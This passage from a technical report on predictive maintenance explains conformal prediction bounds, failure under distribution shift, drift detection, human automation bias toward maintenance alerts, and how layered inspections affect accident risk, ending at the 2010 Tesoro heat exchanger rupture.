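Instead of a single estimate, a model can output a limit, such as "this pump will last at least 38 more days, with 95% confidence". Conformal prediction produces such limits from a model's past errors, and it works with any model. For remaining useful life, the procedure is:

1. Keep 19 machines that ran to failure out of the training data. These are the calibration machines.
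2. Pick one moment at random in each machine's life and record how late the model's estimate was, which is the predicted life minus the true life. An early estimate gives a negative number.
3. Take the largest of the 19 numbers. Suppose it is 32 days.
4. Subtract it from each new estimate. If the model gives a new pump 70 days, report at least 38.

The bound is too long only if the new pump's estimate is later than those of all 19 calibration machines. If the new pump is the same sort of machine as they are, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the latest estimate, so the chance that it is the new pump is 1 in 20, or 5%. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that swapping the machines would not change the probabilities.

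With n calibration machines and a permitted failure rate α for the bound, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. That position must exist, so n has to be at least 1/α − 1. A finite bound with this guarantee therefore needs at least 19 machines at 95%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%.

A plant may have thousands of data windows from each machine, but these don't provide as much evidence as windows from thousands of different machines. If the model overestimates one pump's life because of how the crew installed the pump, it will tend to do so in every window from that pump.

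Because step 2 uses a random moment, the bound is right 95% of the time at one random moment in a new pump's life. To get a bound that holds throughout the life of 95% of pumps, the engineer should record the latest failure time predicted for each calibration machine at any point in its life, which produces a larger margin. Even then, about 10 out of 200 pumps would at some point have a bound longer than their actual remaining life.

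### Measured coverage

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated limits. On the simulated C-MAPSS engines, *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022) confirmed that conformal limits reach the target coverage when the test engines resemble the calibration engines. The paper leaves the case where they differ to future work.

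Lawal and colleagues compared calibrating by machine with calibrating by window, using two-sided 95% intervals. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, the simplest conformal method covered 96% of cases on new engines. When they drew the calibration data at random from all rows, so that the same engines also appeared in the training data, coverage fell to 90%. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage was 90% with whole engines and 78% with random rows.

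The incorrect intervals also looked better because they were about a quarter narrower. The correct ones averaged 66% of the target's range. With remaining life capped at 125 cycles, that is roughly 80 cycles, which is too wide to be much use for scheduling. Even the correct version doesn't meet the strict requirement. Going by the proportions Lawal and colleagues give, they calibrated on roughly 14 to 17 engines and pooled the engines' rows, so the 96% is a good measured result but not a guarantee for each new engine.

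Average coverage can also hide individual machines for which the limits hold much less often. *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026), a study of batteries, reports 90.6% coverage across all cells, against a target of 90%, but only 64.2% for the worst cell and below 85% for 28% of cells. A maintenance planner decides about one machine at a time, so the fleet average is little help if that machine is poorly covered.

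### Why the guarantee fails under shift

Suppose the 19 calibration pumps moved clean water and the plant now uses the same type for slurry, which wears impellers twice as fast. From early signs of wear, the model predicts that a pump will last 70 days, but it will last only 35. The model overestimates its life by 35 days, more than for any of the 19, so even the reported bound of 38 days is too long. The same will happen with most slurry pumps, although the calculation is correct and the software still prints "95%". The new pump no longer has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst case, and its real chance can't be worked out from the old errors.

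Lawal and colleagues tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering data sets, including the jet engines. When the test cases came from the same mix as the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every data set. When the test conditions lay outside the training range or changed what the readings meant, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an answer.

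The results on the two simulated machines differed a lot. On the jet engines, Lawal and colleagues trained on engines with one fault mode and tested on engines that could also develop a second, unseen one. The simplest conformal method still covered 94% of cases, perhaps because its intervals were already so wide. On the other machine, a ship's gas turbine, the model estimated compressor wear. They trained it at speeds up to 21 knots and tested it at 24 to 27 knots, where its typical error was about 14 times as large. One conformal method covered every case with its default settings, but only 54% after they tuned it on the slower speeds.

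Models built from decision trees are particularly weak outside the range of their training data, because a tree's output stays constant beyond its last split, and all its splits lie within that range. If the highest load in training was 80%, the tree makes the same prediction at 100% as at 80%, with a prediction interval of the same width. On a data set about heating buildings, tree-based intervals contained the true value in 2–4% of cases when the windows were larger than any in the training data. XGBoost, the most accurate type of model on three of the four C-MAPSS sets, is built from such trees.

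### Adjustments that restore part of the coverage

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration machines that ran in conditions like the new ones. Each machine's weight is how common its conditions are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. The machine being predicted also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method assumes it is infinite to be safe. If that machine has more than 5% of the total weight, the method can't give a finite 95% bound on the error and should return no answer.

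With 19 calibration machines of weight 1 and a new machine of weight 1, the new machine's share of the total weight is exactly 5%. If the new machine runs at a load three times as common now as in the calibration data, its weight is 3 and its share is 3 out of 22, or 14%, so the method gives no bound. With 99 calibration machines, its share would be 3 out of 102, or 3%, and the method could give a bound. So 19 machines are enough only when conditions haven't changed, and the number needed grows with the size of the shift.

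This worked well in tests by Lawal and colleagues when the new conditions had all occurred in training but had since become more common. Weighted intervals covered 95% of the cases for which the method gave an answer, compared with 89% and 91% for two unweighted conformal methods. On small data sets, the method gave no answer in up to 76% of cases. When the conditions lay entirely outside the training range, it gave no answer in 98% of cases, which is right because the model had no relevant data. A plant would need a fallback for cases without an answer, such as its old inspection schedule.

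Weighting can't correct for a change in what the readings mean. The jet engines with an unseen fault mode gave readings that looked ordinary, so the method answered 63% of cases. It covered 97% of those, but nothing guarantees that coverage will be as high for the next fault mode.

Another approach widens or narrows the interval as true outcomes become known. For remaining useful life, the true outcome becomes known when a machine fails, which rarely happens in a plant that repairs machines in time. The checks on intermediate wear that Roychoudhury and colleagues propose could provide feedback sooner for parts that wear gradually.

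### Detecting drift

Drift is a lasting change in the data during use. A drift detector flags this change so that engineers can check or retrain the model, but it must not flag brief disturbances such as an equipment start-up. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) lists several common detectors, which fall into two groups.

Some detectors compare recent data with older data. KSWIN, for example, uses a standard statistical test to check whether a signal's latest values follow the same distribution as earlier ones. These detectors need no labels, but they also react to harmless changes. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes cases where the data changes but the model stays valid, so the alarm leads to needless retraining. A pump that runs more often at half load will set off such a detector even if the model handles half load well.

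Other drift detectors, such as the Drift Detection Method (DDM), track the model's error rate, which is what matters, and react when it rises. But measuring errors requires the true outcomes, and for a failure predictor these are the same rare, slow-to-arrive outcomes that were already missing.

A detector that reacts to changed inputs is a poor guide to how much the change harms a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight prediction tasks on supply-chain data through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors flagged a shift in all eight. The loss of conformal coverage (how often the model's prediction sets contain the true outcome) ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and it had almost no correlation with the strength of the detectors' signals.

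Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method that falls between the two groups. It raises an alarm when predictive models disagree about new data by more than expected. They tested it on hospital records, among other data. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that the data no longer determines the answer. But if a thermometer starts to read 4 °C low, all the models receive the same wrong temperature and may agree on a wrong answer.

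Lawal and colleagues' only long field record shows a change that would be hard for detectors of this kind to pick up. The record comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street, next to an accurate reference instrument. They trained models on the months before December 2004 and tested them through the winter. At most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, yet from December to March one method's 95% intervals contained the reference value only 69% to 74% of the time. Winter weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its signal related to the actual pollution level. The reference instrument revealed the problem. In a factory, the equivalent is a handheld meter or an occasional inspection of a machine that the model classifies as healthy.

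### When wear looks like drift

When a detector reports drift, engineers usually retrain the model on recent data. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which studied forecasts of computer capacity, found that retraining only after a drift alarm was in most cases about as accurate as retraining every month. This saves work when a company runs many models, but it carries an added risk for failure prediction, because the drift may come from a developing failure.

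*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists equipment ageing as a cause of drift, along with new process settings, varying materials and failing sensors. A digital twin is a computer model that a plant keeps updated to match a real machine. A model that predicts failure needs to detect ageing rather than correct for it, as a twin that controls a process would.

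*BALLAST* (2026) describes a system that uses a digital twin to protect industrial controls from cyberattack. The paper classes gradual pump wear as a maintenance condition and says the twin needs retraining once the pump has drifted by more than about 15%. It estimates that retraining would take two to four days, but this has not been measured. Retraining makes sense for detecting attacks, but if the maintenance team used the same twin to monitor the pump, a pump that had lost 15% of its performance would become the new baseline.

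Frequent updates can keep wear from triggering a drift alarm. Suppose impeller wear cuts a pump's flow by 1% each month, and a detector flags any 5% departure from normal. If software resets the normal level every month from the latest data, the detector never measures more than a 1% change, and the pump loses 11% of its flow in a year without an alarm. Banning updates isn't the answer, though, given the mixed results Shi and colleagues got on water plants.

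A few checks help distinguish wear from harmless drift. A change caused by load disappears when the load returns to its old value, but wear remains. A drifting thermometer will disagree with a second thermometer, while a hot bearing should show up on both. Comparing readings only with earlier ones taken at the same load and speed removes much of the remaining confusion. If the cause is still unclear, someone has to inspect the machine before anyone retrains the model on its recent data.

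A plant can also keep two baselines, one that it updates and one frozen when a technician last confirmed that the machine was healthy. In the impeller example, the change is 1% against the updated baseline and 11% against the frozen one. The frozen baseline will raise false alarms after a legitimate change, such as a new impeller, so the plant has to reset it after each confirmed repair. Resetting it without an inspection would hide the wear again.

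## What do technicians and control-room operators do with predictions?

Technicians ignore many alarms, sometimes for good reasons, and they also treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to leave a machine alone. In a study of truck repairs, a breakdown-prediction tool saved money because technicians made fewer unnecessary repairs, although breakdown costs rose slightly. Experts also follow bad advice. In a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the healthy engine. Showing people the system's confidence or reasoning, or asking them to decide first, may help, but most of the evidence comes from studies of students and volunteers.

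### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

A technician can respond to an alarm by inspecting or repairing the machine, which researchers call compliance. When there is no alarm, the technician can assume the machine is healthy and skip a check, which researchers call reliance. The same person may do too little of one and too much of the other, for example by dismissing most alarms but never inspecting a machine without one.

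Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated output over other available evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe the two errors it produces. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as stopping a healthy pump because the software flagged it, even though its temperature and sound are normal. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, such as leaving a grinding bearing in service because the screen is green.

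Both errors count as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that contradicted the model. If a pump has one sensor and only the model reads it, an operator who trusts the model's all-clear has no other evidence to check. Telling that operator to be more vigilant won't help, but a second sensor or a regular inspection might. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so a mistake by a technician who has ten minutes to check 60 machines might not count.

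False alarms make people less willing to act on alarms, an effect called alarm fatigue when it follows long exposure to many alarms. Misses should make people less willing to trust that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an imperfect automated aid. An aid that tended to miss events seemed to reduce only the students' reliance on its silence. One that tended to raise false alarms reduced both their response to alarms and their reliance on silence, and it hurt their overall performance more.

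The lab result may be too optimistic about misses. Participants in an experiment soon find out that the aid has missed something, whereas a plant may find out only when a machine fails. Operators can therefore go on trusting the absence of an alarm for years, even if the model has a high miss rate.

### A breakdown-prediction tool for truck technicians

The most detailed evidence on what maintenance staff do with predictions comes from truck maintenance, not factories. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied several hundred technicians who maintain a large company's heavy-duty trucks. In March 2020, the company bought a machine-learning tool that raises an alert when it predicts a high risk of a failure, such as overheating or a coolant leak.

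Technicians could already see all the data the tool used, but there was far too much of it. A truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes in a typical day, and a technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks, so each technician gets about 300 to 600 codes a day. Technicians told the researchers that the false-positive rate of these codes was extremely high. The new tool reduced the warnings to a number that a person could look at, with about 40% of trucks having an alert in any given month.

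Harris and Yellen compared the six months before the tool's introduction with a 20-month period that began a year after it. In the later period, high-severity alerts accompanied 21.4% of engine breakdowns and 2.3% of truck-weeks without a breakdown. About 1.7% of truck-weeks had a breakdown, so these figures imply that roughly one high-severity alert in seven accompanied a breakdown. The share of useful alerts is probably higher, because some repairs made after alerts must have prevented breakdowns.

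Technicians responded to the alerts. To estimate by how much, Harris and Yellen trained a model to identify when the tool would have raised alerts in the period before the company had it. In those weeks, technicians were already 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than in the week before, because they had noticed some of the same signs. Once they could see the alerts, the increase was 26.3 points, so the estimated effect of the alert was 18 points. For medium-severity alerts, which predicted breakdowns less well, the effect was only about 5 points.

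But across the whole fleet, technicians repaired about 11% of trucks in a given week both before and after the tool was introduced, and breakdowns were slightly but not significantly more frequent afterwards. The pandemic had disrupted the supply of parts, the average repair cost 21% more, and workshops had longer backlogs, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of those changes.

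Harris and Yellen dealt with this by building a model of the technician's decision:

1. They assumed that a technician repairs a truck when the perceived risk of a breakdown exceeds the cost of the repair divided by the cost of a breakdown. If a repair costs $600 and a breakdown $5,000, the threshold is 12%. The full model also takes account of how a repair now affects later weeks.
2. They separated perceived risk from cost by using different kinds of data. Differences in repairs that follow the sensor readings reveal what technicians believe about risk, and differences that follow the workshop's backlog reveal cost.
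3. They estimated the technicians' beliefs with and without the tool, and checked how well each set of beliefs predicted real breakdowns.
4. They simulated 500,000 truck-years for each set of beliefs, holding repair costs at their earlier level.

The last column of the table describes a technician who uses the researchers' own prediction model, which they treat as the true risk.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Knowing the estimated true risk |
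|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of technicians' beliefs about breakdowns | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Truck-weeks with a different decision from the best one | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Yearly cost per truck above the minimum | $283 | $43 | $0 |

The tool saved $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, or $480 if it costs $10,000. That is 85% of what better decisions could have saved. The share was 79% in an earlier version of the analysis in Harris's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization*, so the result held up reasonably well when the method changed. Harris (2025) still lists the study as a working paper, so it has not completed full journal review.

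These savings are simulated and assume that technicians know nothing about a truck's risk beyond the recorded data. That assumption fails if, for example, a driver mentions an odd noise. The study also had no comparison fleet without the tool, so some of the improvement in judgement could have come from an extra year or two of experience.

### Fewer repairs and slightly more breakdowns

All of the savings came from repairs that technicians no longer made. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. At $5,000 per breakdown, a fleet of 700 trucks would have about eight more breakdowns a year, on top of the roughly 500 it would otherwise have had. The increase is small and may be within the error of the estimates. The fleet's managers had bought the tool to catch breakdowns, but its main benefit was to reassure technicians that some trucks didn't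 need work.

Without the tool, technicians overestimated the risk of a breakdown by 10 percentage points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks. Harris and Yellen suggest that the absence of an alert kept technicians from making expensive repairs in those cases. They also say that a technician who used to repair too much for fear of blame may feel safe doing less, because a missing alert provides "cover" if the truck then breaks down.

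The absence of an alert, however, was only weak evidence that an engine was healthy. The high-severity alerts missed 79% of breakdowns, so a week without one lowered the chance of a breakdown only from about 1.7% to 1.4%. Someone who had been overestimating the risk would be right to relax a little, but someone who took the lack of an alert as proof of a healthy engine would be wrong nearly as often as someone who assumed the engine was healthy without using the tool.

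A technician who minimises cost will use better predictions to save on repairs if money is being wasted there, and this can leave the number of failures unchanged or slightly higher. That may be acceptable when the failure is a truck stopping at the roadside. When it is a burst seal on a solvent pump, the plant has to check that failures have fallen, because a lower maintenance bill doesn't show that they have.

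### Alerts that technicians did not follow

Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts. Some repairs may have come later, but many alerts led to no repair.

Much of this apparent alarm fatigue may have been sensible. Harris and Yellen's cost estimates imply that, on average, a repair in the later period was worth making only if the chance of a breakdown exceeded about 11.5%. Roughly one alert in seven was matched by a breakdown, so the risk after an average alert was only a little above that threshold. The threshold also varied a lot from week to week. If a part was unavailable or the workshop was full, leaving the truck alone could be cheaper even after a good alert. The tool had no information about costs, so technicians had to weigh them.

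The same behaviour would be a serious mistake where a failure can injure someone. Suppose a repair still costs $600 but a failure costs $600,000, counting harm to people. The break-even risk is then 0.1%, so an alert that is right one time in seven should almost always lead to action. A technician who has learned on cheap equipment that most alerts can wait may carry the habit to a machine where they can't. A plant can prevent this by marking which alerts concern dangerous failures and setting a required response to them, so that technicians don't have to make the calculation themselves.

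Fatigue is more plausible in the German chassis plant that Herrmann studied, where frequent false warnings risked eroding trust in the system. Herrmann used four interviews and company documents and did not measure response rates, so the study is better evidence of how fatigue could develop than of how large the effect is.

### Pilots who shut down the wrong engine

Jovchevski and colleagues describe the best-known test of commission errors, in which people act on wrong automated advice. In the test, by Mosier and colleagues (1992), pilots in a simulator had an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down that engine, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

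The gap between 75% and 25% is large, but its precision depends on how many pilots took part. If the figures represent three crews out of four and one out of four, chance could explain much of the difference. Even without the software, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

Parts of this situation exist in plants. A refinery may run two identical pumps side by side, and an operator who believes a wrong alarm could stop the healthy one and leave the damaged one running. As in the cockpit, another display may show contrary evidence, and the operator may have little time to look at it.

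The error should be less common with most maintenance predictions than it was with the checklist. A forecast that a bearing will fail within 30 days leaves time to send someone with a vibration meter. The checklist also told pilots what to do, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. An alert that reads "high vibration on pump B" should therefore be safer than one that reads "stop pump B", at least when operators have time to think. The 75% figure applies better to an automated adviser in a control room than to a maintenance dashboard, and even in a control room the true share could be very different.

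The difficulty of checking advice also affects how much people rely on it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that the bias, long associated with multitasking, also occurs in people doing a single task, and that the effort of verifying the output may be part of the reason. Verification takes more effort when the prediction concerns a pump on the far side of a site. Some studies find that people rely on automation more when rushed, while others find that they rely on it less.

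Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. In a study of mammograms, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. Training may help more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and people who choose a military academy may already have been less prone to it.

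### Control rooms and maintenance teams

Control-room operators respond to alarms within minutes, so researchers can study many responses in a simulator. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) split 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23 and had them run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third had the filtering and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI decision-support system.

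Each volunteer handled three faults. In two, the nitrogen supply that maintains pressure in a methanol tank malfunctioned. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor while alarms filled the screen. Only a worker out in the plant could fix the cooling, so the volunteer had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes.

Amazu and colleagues tested whether the operator actions that a control system already records can predict if an operator will cope. These records include how long the operator took to switch a valve to manual, how many process displays and procedures they opened, and how many alarms they silenced or acknowledged. The researchers used logistic regression to select the most useful measures, then a Bayesian network, which models how the measures depend on one another and can still give a probability if some are missing. Several measures had predictive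 value. A plant using this approach wouldn't need to fit operators with eye trackers or electrodes.

Some of these predictions may be less impressive than they sound, because a slow reaction is almost part of a slow recovery. An operator who takes five minutes to switch the nitrogen valve to manual is unlikely to have restored the pressure in three. The overall performance grade is also relative. The fastest quarter of participants count as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the rest as "poor", so about half would be poor even if everyone had kept the plant safe. The separate scale of consequences, which runs from safe to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor, is more useful for judging safety. The participants were also students with an average age of 25, who may behave differently from operators who have run the same unit for a decade.

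Maintenance planners usually have more time, but they have trouble finding the relevant data. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot built on a large language model for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot users reported a lower mental workload and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. Participants' self-rated skill with data made no reliable difference.

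A plant that replaces its dashboards with a chatbot should therefore not expect better decisions about difficult cases, although staff may find simple questions easier to answer. The tasks used fixed data, so the experiment offers little evidence about alarm floods, in which readings change every second. It also measured whether people said they would rely on the tool, not whether they would notice its wrong answers.

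Organisations also decide how much thinking to leave to people. Some staff Herrmann interviewed at the car plant expected nearly every warning to be genuine, which would let software book the repair slot, assign the crew and order the parts while one supervisor approved each step. Herrmann warns that approving a long stream of steps is monotonous and encourages overtrust. The plant operators also pointed out that a supervisor responsible for a whole series of robot stations would not know the individual machines as they did. Such a supervisor would have less evidence to contradict a wrong prediction.

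Blame also affects how staff use predictions. A technician who opens an unflagged pump and finds nothing has visibly wasted an afternoon, while one who leaves it shut can point to the lack of an alarm if the pump later fails. Herrmann recommends that supervisors and colleagues show they value challenges to the AI, and that anyone who overrides an alarm record this in a way the service team can understand. Without these practices, staff have a personal reason to rely on the absence of an alarm even when they suspect a fault.

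### Showing how confident the system is

One remedy for a system that is sometimes wrong is to tell people how sure it is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

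For eight puzzles, the confidence was well calibrated: high for right answers and low for wrong ones. For seven it was miscalibrated, with the pattern reversed, and for the other five it was medium. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

Miscalibration did damage in both directions:

- Among people whose first answer was right, roughly three in ten switched to the AI's wrong answer when it came with high confidence. With low confidence, about one in eight did.
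- Among people whose first answer was wrong, more than four in five kept it when the AI's right answer came with low confidence. With high confidence, somewhat over a third did.

The 20-point gain is close to a best case because the label on a well-calibrated puzzle showed whether the advice was right. In normal use, a calibrated system that is 90% confident is still wrong one time in ten. The gain also depends on how many of the eight puzzles came with right advice, since only right advice can correct a wrong answer. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may reflect which puzzles were harder.

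A plant would have trouble getting confidence labels this accurate, because it has few failures to check them against. Labels that were accurate last year can also become misleading when conditions change, as happened with the prediction intervals that Lawal and colleagues tested.

For failure warnings, ignoring correct low-confidence advice is probably the greater danger. Faults are rare, so even a good alarm may mean only a 10% chance of failure, which a display might label "low confidence". The puzzle study suggests that most people would then stick with their first opinion, for example that the pump sounds fine. But a 10% chance of a solvent leak calls for an inspection today. Instead of that label, the display should show the risk next to the level at which the plant has decided to act.

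### Explaining the prediction

Explanations are supposed to help people spot a bad prediction by showing what it is based on. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) tested this on 24 chemical engineering students. The students used a maintenance aid that judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was normal, slightly faulty or failed. They had to decide for themselves which state was correct, using a method the researchers had taught them.

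The aid was wrong in 8 of the 48 cases. In four it had used the wrong sensor measurements, and in the other four it had weighted the measurements wrongly. Each student worked with four versions of the screen, which showed no explanation, the weight of each measurement, the if–then rules behind the judgement, or both. Some explanations showed the error itself, but none had a significant effect on the students' accuracy, rejection of wrong advice, trust, workload or speed.

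This is weak evidence that explanations don't work, because each student saw only two wrong judgements per version, or 48 for the whole group. The best estimate is that showing the weights raised the odds of rejecting wrong advice by 42%, but the statistical uncertainty runs from a 40% reduction to more than a threefold increase. The study could easily have missed a useful or harmful effect. The students had also learned to calculate the answer without the aid, so they needed an explanation less than a technician facing a model with hundreds of inputs would.

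Explanations can also persuade people that incorrect advice is right, as happened in earlier work that Fregosi and colleagues cite. An explanation of a bearing prediction helps if a technician can test it independently. If the explanation is "vibration peaks at the rate expected for an outer-race pit", the technician can measure that frequency with another instrument. A bar chart of abstract features gives the technician nothing to check on the machine.

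### Deciding before seeing the advice

Herrmann suggests encouraging staff to consider what they would decide before they look at the AI's proposal. They can then compare the proposal with their own opinion and have a reason to look again if the two differ.

The puzzle study doesn't test whether answering first reduces over-reliance, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. But roughly three in ten people with the right answer still gave it up for confident wrong advice, so a first opinion is limited protection. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea more directly by comparing ordinary explanations with designs that made people stop and think, including one that required a decision before the advice appeared. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less, which is a problem in a workplace where staff can bypass a step they dislike.

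Jovchevski and colleagues propose similar friction, with software that prompts operators to question a recommendation or presents reasons against it. Such prompts suit decisions that take hours or days, such as whether to open a gearbox, but they would be dangerous during a reactor fault, when each extra click delays the response.

Deciding first also doesn't protect against omission errors, because technicians don't form an opinion about a machine that never appears on the list. To protect against these errors, a plant would have to add some unflagged machines to the list without telling technicians which ones the model had flagged.

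### Losing the skill to check

All these remedies depend on the person being able to tell a good prediction from a bad one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this ability. According to the summary of her argument in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while wearing down the skill they need for it.

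Maintenance technicians could lose skill without anyone noticing. A technician who used to walk round 200 pumps each month heard what healthy ones sounded like and sometimes caught a fault early. If the model now chooses which five pumps to visit, the technician gets much less practice, nearly all of it on machines already flagged as suspicious. Harris and Yellen's data can't show whether this happened to the truck technicians, because everyone had the tool in the later period. Their judgement was better with it, but that is little evidence of how they would do if it stopped working.

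Airlines faced this problem earlier. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2013 safety alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The equivalent in a plant would be for technicians to regularly inspect randomly chosen machines without seeing the model's output.

Such rounds would keep technicians familiar with healthy machines and give the plant some evidence about what the model misses, but would offer little practice with faults. If one in 753 unflagged bearings is faulty, as in the earlier example of 1,000 bearings, a technician who inspects 20 a month will encounter a fault about once every three years. Technicians would have to practice on damaged parts kept for training and on recordings of past failures mixed with recordings of healthy machines. Testing them on those recordings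 every year, without the model, would show whether their skill was declining before the plant had to rely on it.

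## How does a wrong prediction lead to an accident?

A wrong prediction rarely causes an accident by itself, because most plants have other checks that can catch the same fault. It becomes dangerous when staff drop or relax those checks, or when the checks miss the same faults as the model. Suppose a scheduled inspection misses 10% of dangerous defects. Replacing it with a model that misses 20% would double the number of missed defects, while using both would cut the share missed from 10% to 2%, provided their misses are independent.

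### Five routes to an accident

Suppose a pump that moves hot solvent has a worn seal. If the model scores the pump as normal, no technician visits it and the seal bursts. The model has made the plant less safe only if somebody would otherwise have found the wear, for example on a weekly round that the plant has since cancelled.

A manager may also postpone a repair because the model overestimates the equipment's remaining useful life. Suppose the model predicts that the seal will last 70 days, and the next planned shutdown is in 60. If the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 12 days, the seal has about a one in five chance of failing before the shutdown. The real chance is probably higher, because the manager postpones the repairs with the longest predictions, and those are more likely to be overestimates.

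Cutting back on inspections can increase the risk of failure more than one might expect. Suppose seal wear is visible for six months before the seal bursts, and an inspector misses it one time in ten. With inspections every three months, two fall within those six months, and only 1% of worn seals get past both if the inspectors' mistakes are independent. With one inspection a year, half the worn seals burst before an inspector sees the wear, and the total share missed rises to 55%.

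Staff can also dismiss a correct alarm. The truck technicians that Harris and Yellen studied ignored many alerts for good reasons, but an important alert may look just like the others.

Acting on a false alarm can be harmful too. A crew that opens a healthy pump has to isolate and drain it first, then refit the seal and restart it, and can make a mistake at any step. If one opening in 1,000 causes a leak on restart, 20 needless openings a year would cause an average of one leak every 50 years.

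### How much a second check helps

Suppose a plant develops 0.1 dangerous defects a year. Its inspections miss 10% of them and its model misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of defects, so 0.002 defects a year go undetected.

| Checks in use | Share of defects missed | Undetected defects per year | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | 10% | 0.01 | 100 years |
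| Model only | 20% | 0.02 | 50 years |
| Both, independent | 2% | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Both, but inspectors relax and miss 40% | 8% | 0.008 | 125 years |
| Both, with 5% of defects invisible to either | 5.8% | 0.0058 | about 170 years |

A plant that uses both the model and human inspection and then cancels the inspection has ten times as many undetected defects, although the model is as good as before. If the inspectors stay but check less carefully because they trust the model, most of the benefit of adding it disappears. If they missed half the defects, the plant would be no safer than it was without the model.

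The model reduces undetected defects by at most 0.008 a year. Twenty needless openings a year would add 0.02 leaks, so a model with many false alarms could do more harm than good, depending on how risky each opening is.

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the defects that one check misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose neither check can find 5% of defects, because they are cracks that an inspector can't see and that don't change the vibration. The inspection also misses another 5% of all defects, and the model another 15%. If those other misses are independent, they overlap on about 0.8% of defects. Both checks therefore miss about 5.8% in total, nearly three times the 2% from multiplying the miss rates. In the worst case, the model misses everything the inspection misses, so adding it catches no more defects.

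Checks can miss the same fault if they use the same sensor or rely on the same assumption about how a machine fails. They can also fail together because the same people neglect them. Testing each check separately won't reveal this problem, because each can have exactly the miss rate that the plant expected.

### What accident reports can reveal

Official reports would be a slow way to find out whether machine-learning models cause accidents. If 50 plants relied on the model alone, together they would have about one undetected dangerous defect a year. If one in ten of these defects led to an accident big enough for a public investigation, a report would appear about once a decade. Investigators might blame a worn seal and poor maintenance without examining the software.

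Companies also leave failures out of shared records. In 2010, a heat exchanger at a Tesoro oil refinery burst and killed seven people. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), Tesoro did not formally report the failure to the American Petroleum Institute (API), which collects such cases. If a type of accident is missing from the reports, that is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

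Investigators have, however, described in detail how older prediction and monitoring tools contributed to accidents, including an industry chart, a tank gauge and helicopter gearbox monitors. None of these was a machine-learning model, and only the chart was used at a refinery, so these cases are analogies.

### A chart that placed a failing vessel in the safe zone

The Tesoro heat exchanger in Anacortes, Washington, burst on 2 April 2010 and released hydrogen and naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, at more than 500°F (260°C). The mixture ignited.

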